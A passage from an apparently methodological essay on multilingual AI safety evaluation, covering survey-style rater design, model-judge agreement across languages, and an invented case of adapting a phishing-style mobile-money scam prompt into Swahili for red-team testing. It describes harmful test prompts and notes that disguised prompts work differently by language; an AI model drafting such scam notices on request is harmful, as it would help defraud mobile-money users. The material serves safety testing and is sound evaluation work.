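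Survey methods can show what people in a country consider harmful and how far they disagree, but not whether a model should defer to them, for example where the law forbids criticism of a ruler. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) calls for AI that respects local laws and reflects cultural norms. For the company's own consumer products, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) doesn't let localization override its more important principles, except for legal compliance. Whether a model should defer is a policy decision, and the people who make it need legal advice and the views of those it affects.

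### Raters as survey respondents

Survey practice carries over most directly to having people label prompts and responses. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) points out that a labelling task resembles a web survey and is open to many of the same errors. In one experiment it describes, people judged whether tweets were hateful and whether they were offensive. They flagged more tweets when the two questions appeared on separate screens, and models trained on those labels performed better.

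Raters' backgrounds can also affect their labels. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that conservative raters are less likely to flag anti-Black language. They recommend testing instructions in cognitive interviews, as survey researchers do with questions. For example, a safety team could ask Indian and Korean raters what they think "encourages illegal acts" means before they label anything.

Agreement between raters in *Pluralis* varied widely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Agreement among Korean raters was above 0.9 on English prompts and about 0.5 on Korean ones. A commercial vendor supplied most of the raters for the English prompts, while researchers rated the Korean ones, so the gap may not be due to language.

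Model judges need checking in each language too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study in which models and people agreed fairly well on which of two responses was better. They agreed less when scoring one response at a time, as most safety benchmarks do, and agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that in the governments' joint test of ten languages, each member country reviewed the automated grader in its own language.

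### Training data, size and speed

Training examples don't have to be comparable across languages. As Eckman and colleagues explain, a survey estimates something about a population, while training labels teach a model patterns it can apply to new cases. A developer can write 5,000 examples about mobile money for Kenya and none for Germany, without testing them for DIF. The labels still have to be right, because if an annotator wrongly marks an ordinary religious question as dangerous, the model may learn to refuse similar questions.

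Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, propose two ways to produce such data. A model can write examples and revise them according to principles about local harms, or it can revise translated examples to restore what the translation lost. They want linguists, anthropologists and native speakers to help write the principles and check the results. They also refer AI researchers to studies of cross-cultural adaptation, including one on questionnaires for choosing assistive technology.

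A benchmark used for training loses much of its value as a test. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) took all its multilingual training prompts from XSafety. A model trained on those prompts may do well on XSafety without being equally safe on other prompts.

Benchmarks can also become outdated within months because models improve quickly. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the average one. Careful team translation is hard to fit into that schedule. If three people spend ten minutes together on each prompt, 1,000 prompts in ten languages take 5,000 hours. Doing this for only 100 of the prompts takes 500 hours, and quicker checks can cover the rest. The team can also reuse much of its work in the next version, including notes on local scams, lists of misleading words and tested rater instructions.

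### Three objections

One objection is that some harms are the same everywhere. Instructions for a chemical weapon are as dangerous in Peru as in Poland, so a close translation by someone who knows the technical vocabulary may be enough. It would help to first sort prompts into global and local harms. According to *XL-SafetyBench*, the Aya red-teaming dataset already labels its harmful prompts this way.

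But even when a harm is universal, tests for it may not be comparable across languages. Disguised prompts about such harms seem to have become less effective in Korean, and judges can still make mistakes. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that model judges in the governments' joint test differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

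Models can now adapt prompts cheaply, and their drafts save a great deal of work, but the model used to write a test may have the same gaps as the model being tested. If both lack information about a new scam in Kisumu, the benchmark will omit it and the tested model will look safer than it is. Eckman and colleagues report that labellers tend to trust suggested answers too much, so reviewers who see only the model's draft may not notice the omission. Local writers should therefore list the harms they know about before seeing the model's list. Comparing the two lists would also show how much the local writers add.

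Adaptation can destroy comparison, as a survey researcher might object, but safety developers can run both the translated and the adapted version.

In *Pluralis*, teams in each country chose their own hazards but mostly wrote prompts from shared templates such as "Should I ...?", first in English and then in local languages. The shared format removes one source of difference, but a Korean taboo may still be easier or harder to recognise than an Indian one. The Korean team thought the templates could be improved and rewrote some prompts to include realistic social situations.

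### A payment scam in Kenya

*Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Kenya took part in the joint test and that Swahili was one of the ten languages tested. The following example is invented.

A developer uses an English prompt to ask a model to write a fake security alert from a payment app, so that users will give away their login details. The developer wants a version of the prompt for Kenya, where many people keep money in an account on their phone and withdraw cash from local agents.

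In the drafting step, a safety specialist writes a note explaining that the prompt tests whether a model will pose as a financial service to steal from its customers. Two translators who know Kenya then translate the prompt separately. One keeps the payment app, and the other replaces it with a mobile-money service.

In the review step, the translators meet with a reviewer, the safety specialist and someone who handles complaints about mobile-money fraud. The complaints officer says that customers would find a login alert odd and are more likely to receive a false notice about a mistaken payment. The team adopts the false notice because it still impersonates the service and is meant to steal money. The team also keeps the close translation of the login alert as a separate item, and an adjudicator approves both.

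In back-translation, a translator who hasn't seen the original puts the adapted prompt back into English. The coordinator has a list of approved changes, so she expects the payment app to be missing. But the English version is now a request for "a notice about a mistaken payment", with nothing to show that the notice is fake. The word "fake" is missing from the Swahili too, and the team puts it back because an employee of the service could honestly make the request without it.

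A trained interviewer shows the Swahili prompt to 15 mobile-money users, including market traders and older villagers, and asks what the writer wants. All of them recognise an attempted fraud. Several people in Nairobi add that the prompt reads like a government form, and that a real swindler would mix English words into the Swahili. The team writes a more natural version and tests it with new participants. Yong and colleagues also want safety tests to include the mixed language people really use.

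**Item analysis.** A statistician has 40 models answer four versions of the prompt, and a model judge counts the unsafe responses.

| | Payment app | Mobile money |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 12 |
| Swahili | 5 | 18 |

Switching from English to Swahili adds one unsafe response in the payment-app version, and switching from the payment app to mobile money adds eight in English. If the two effects added up, the Swahili mobile-money version would have 4 + 1 + 8 = 13 unsafe responses, but it has 18. Swahili-speaking raters read the responses to all four versions. In five of the 18, they found that the model had written a warning to customers that quoted a fake notice as an example, and the judge had misclassified the warning as a scam. They found no such errors in the other versions, so the corrected count is 13, as expected if the effects add up.

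The developer now knows that the judge needs better instructions. The remaining difference suggests that models often miss this scam in either language. If so, more safety training in Swahili alone would not help much. One prompt is too little evidence to decide about training, so the team should look for the same pattern in other mobile-money prompts.

### Methods and expertise for five tasks

The scam prompt went through every step because the developer wanted both to compare languages and to test for a local harm. A team with only one of these aims can skip some steps. The table lists a suitable method for each of five common tasks, along with the people each method requires.

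| Task | Fitting method | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing languages | Translate a fixed set of prompts closely, adapt only what would otherwise change the request, and test each prompt for DIF | Translators, a safety specialist and a statistician |
| Finding local harms | Have local people write new prompts, and interview others about what the prompts mean | People who know local crime, law and customs, and a trained interviewer |
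| Making training data | Translate examples of universal harms, and write or adapt local examples freely | Native speakers who can label harm correctly, and machine learning engineers |
| Writing harm rules | Study local law and opinion, then decide openly which local norms the model should follow | Lawyers, social scientists, people the rules affect, and the developer's policy staff |
| Judging responses | Test the rating instructions in interviews, and check model judges against human raters in every language | Native-speaking raters, a survey methodologist, and technical experts for specialised harms |

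A developer comparing languages should also report the result for each one, because an average can hide a serious failure. Yong and colleagues recalculated the XSafety results for Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages, but scored only 18 in Bengali.
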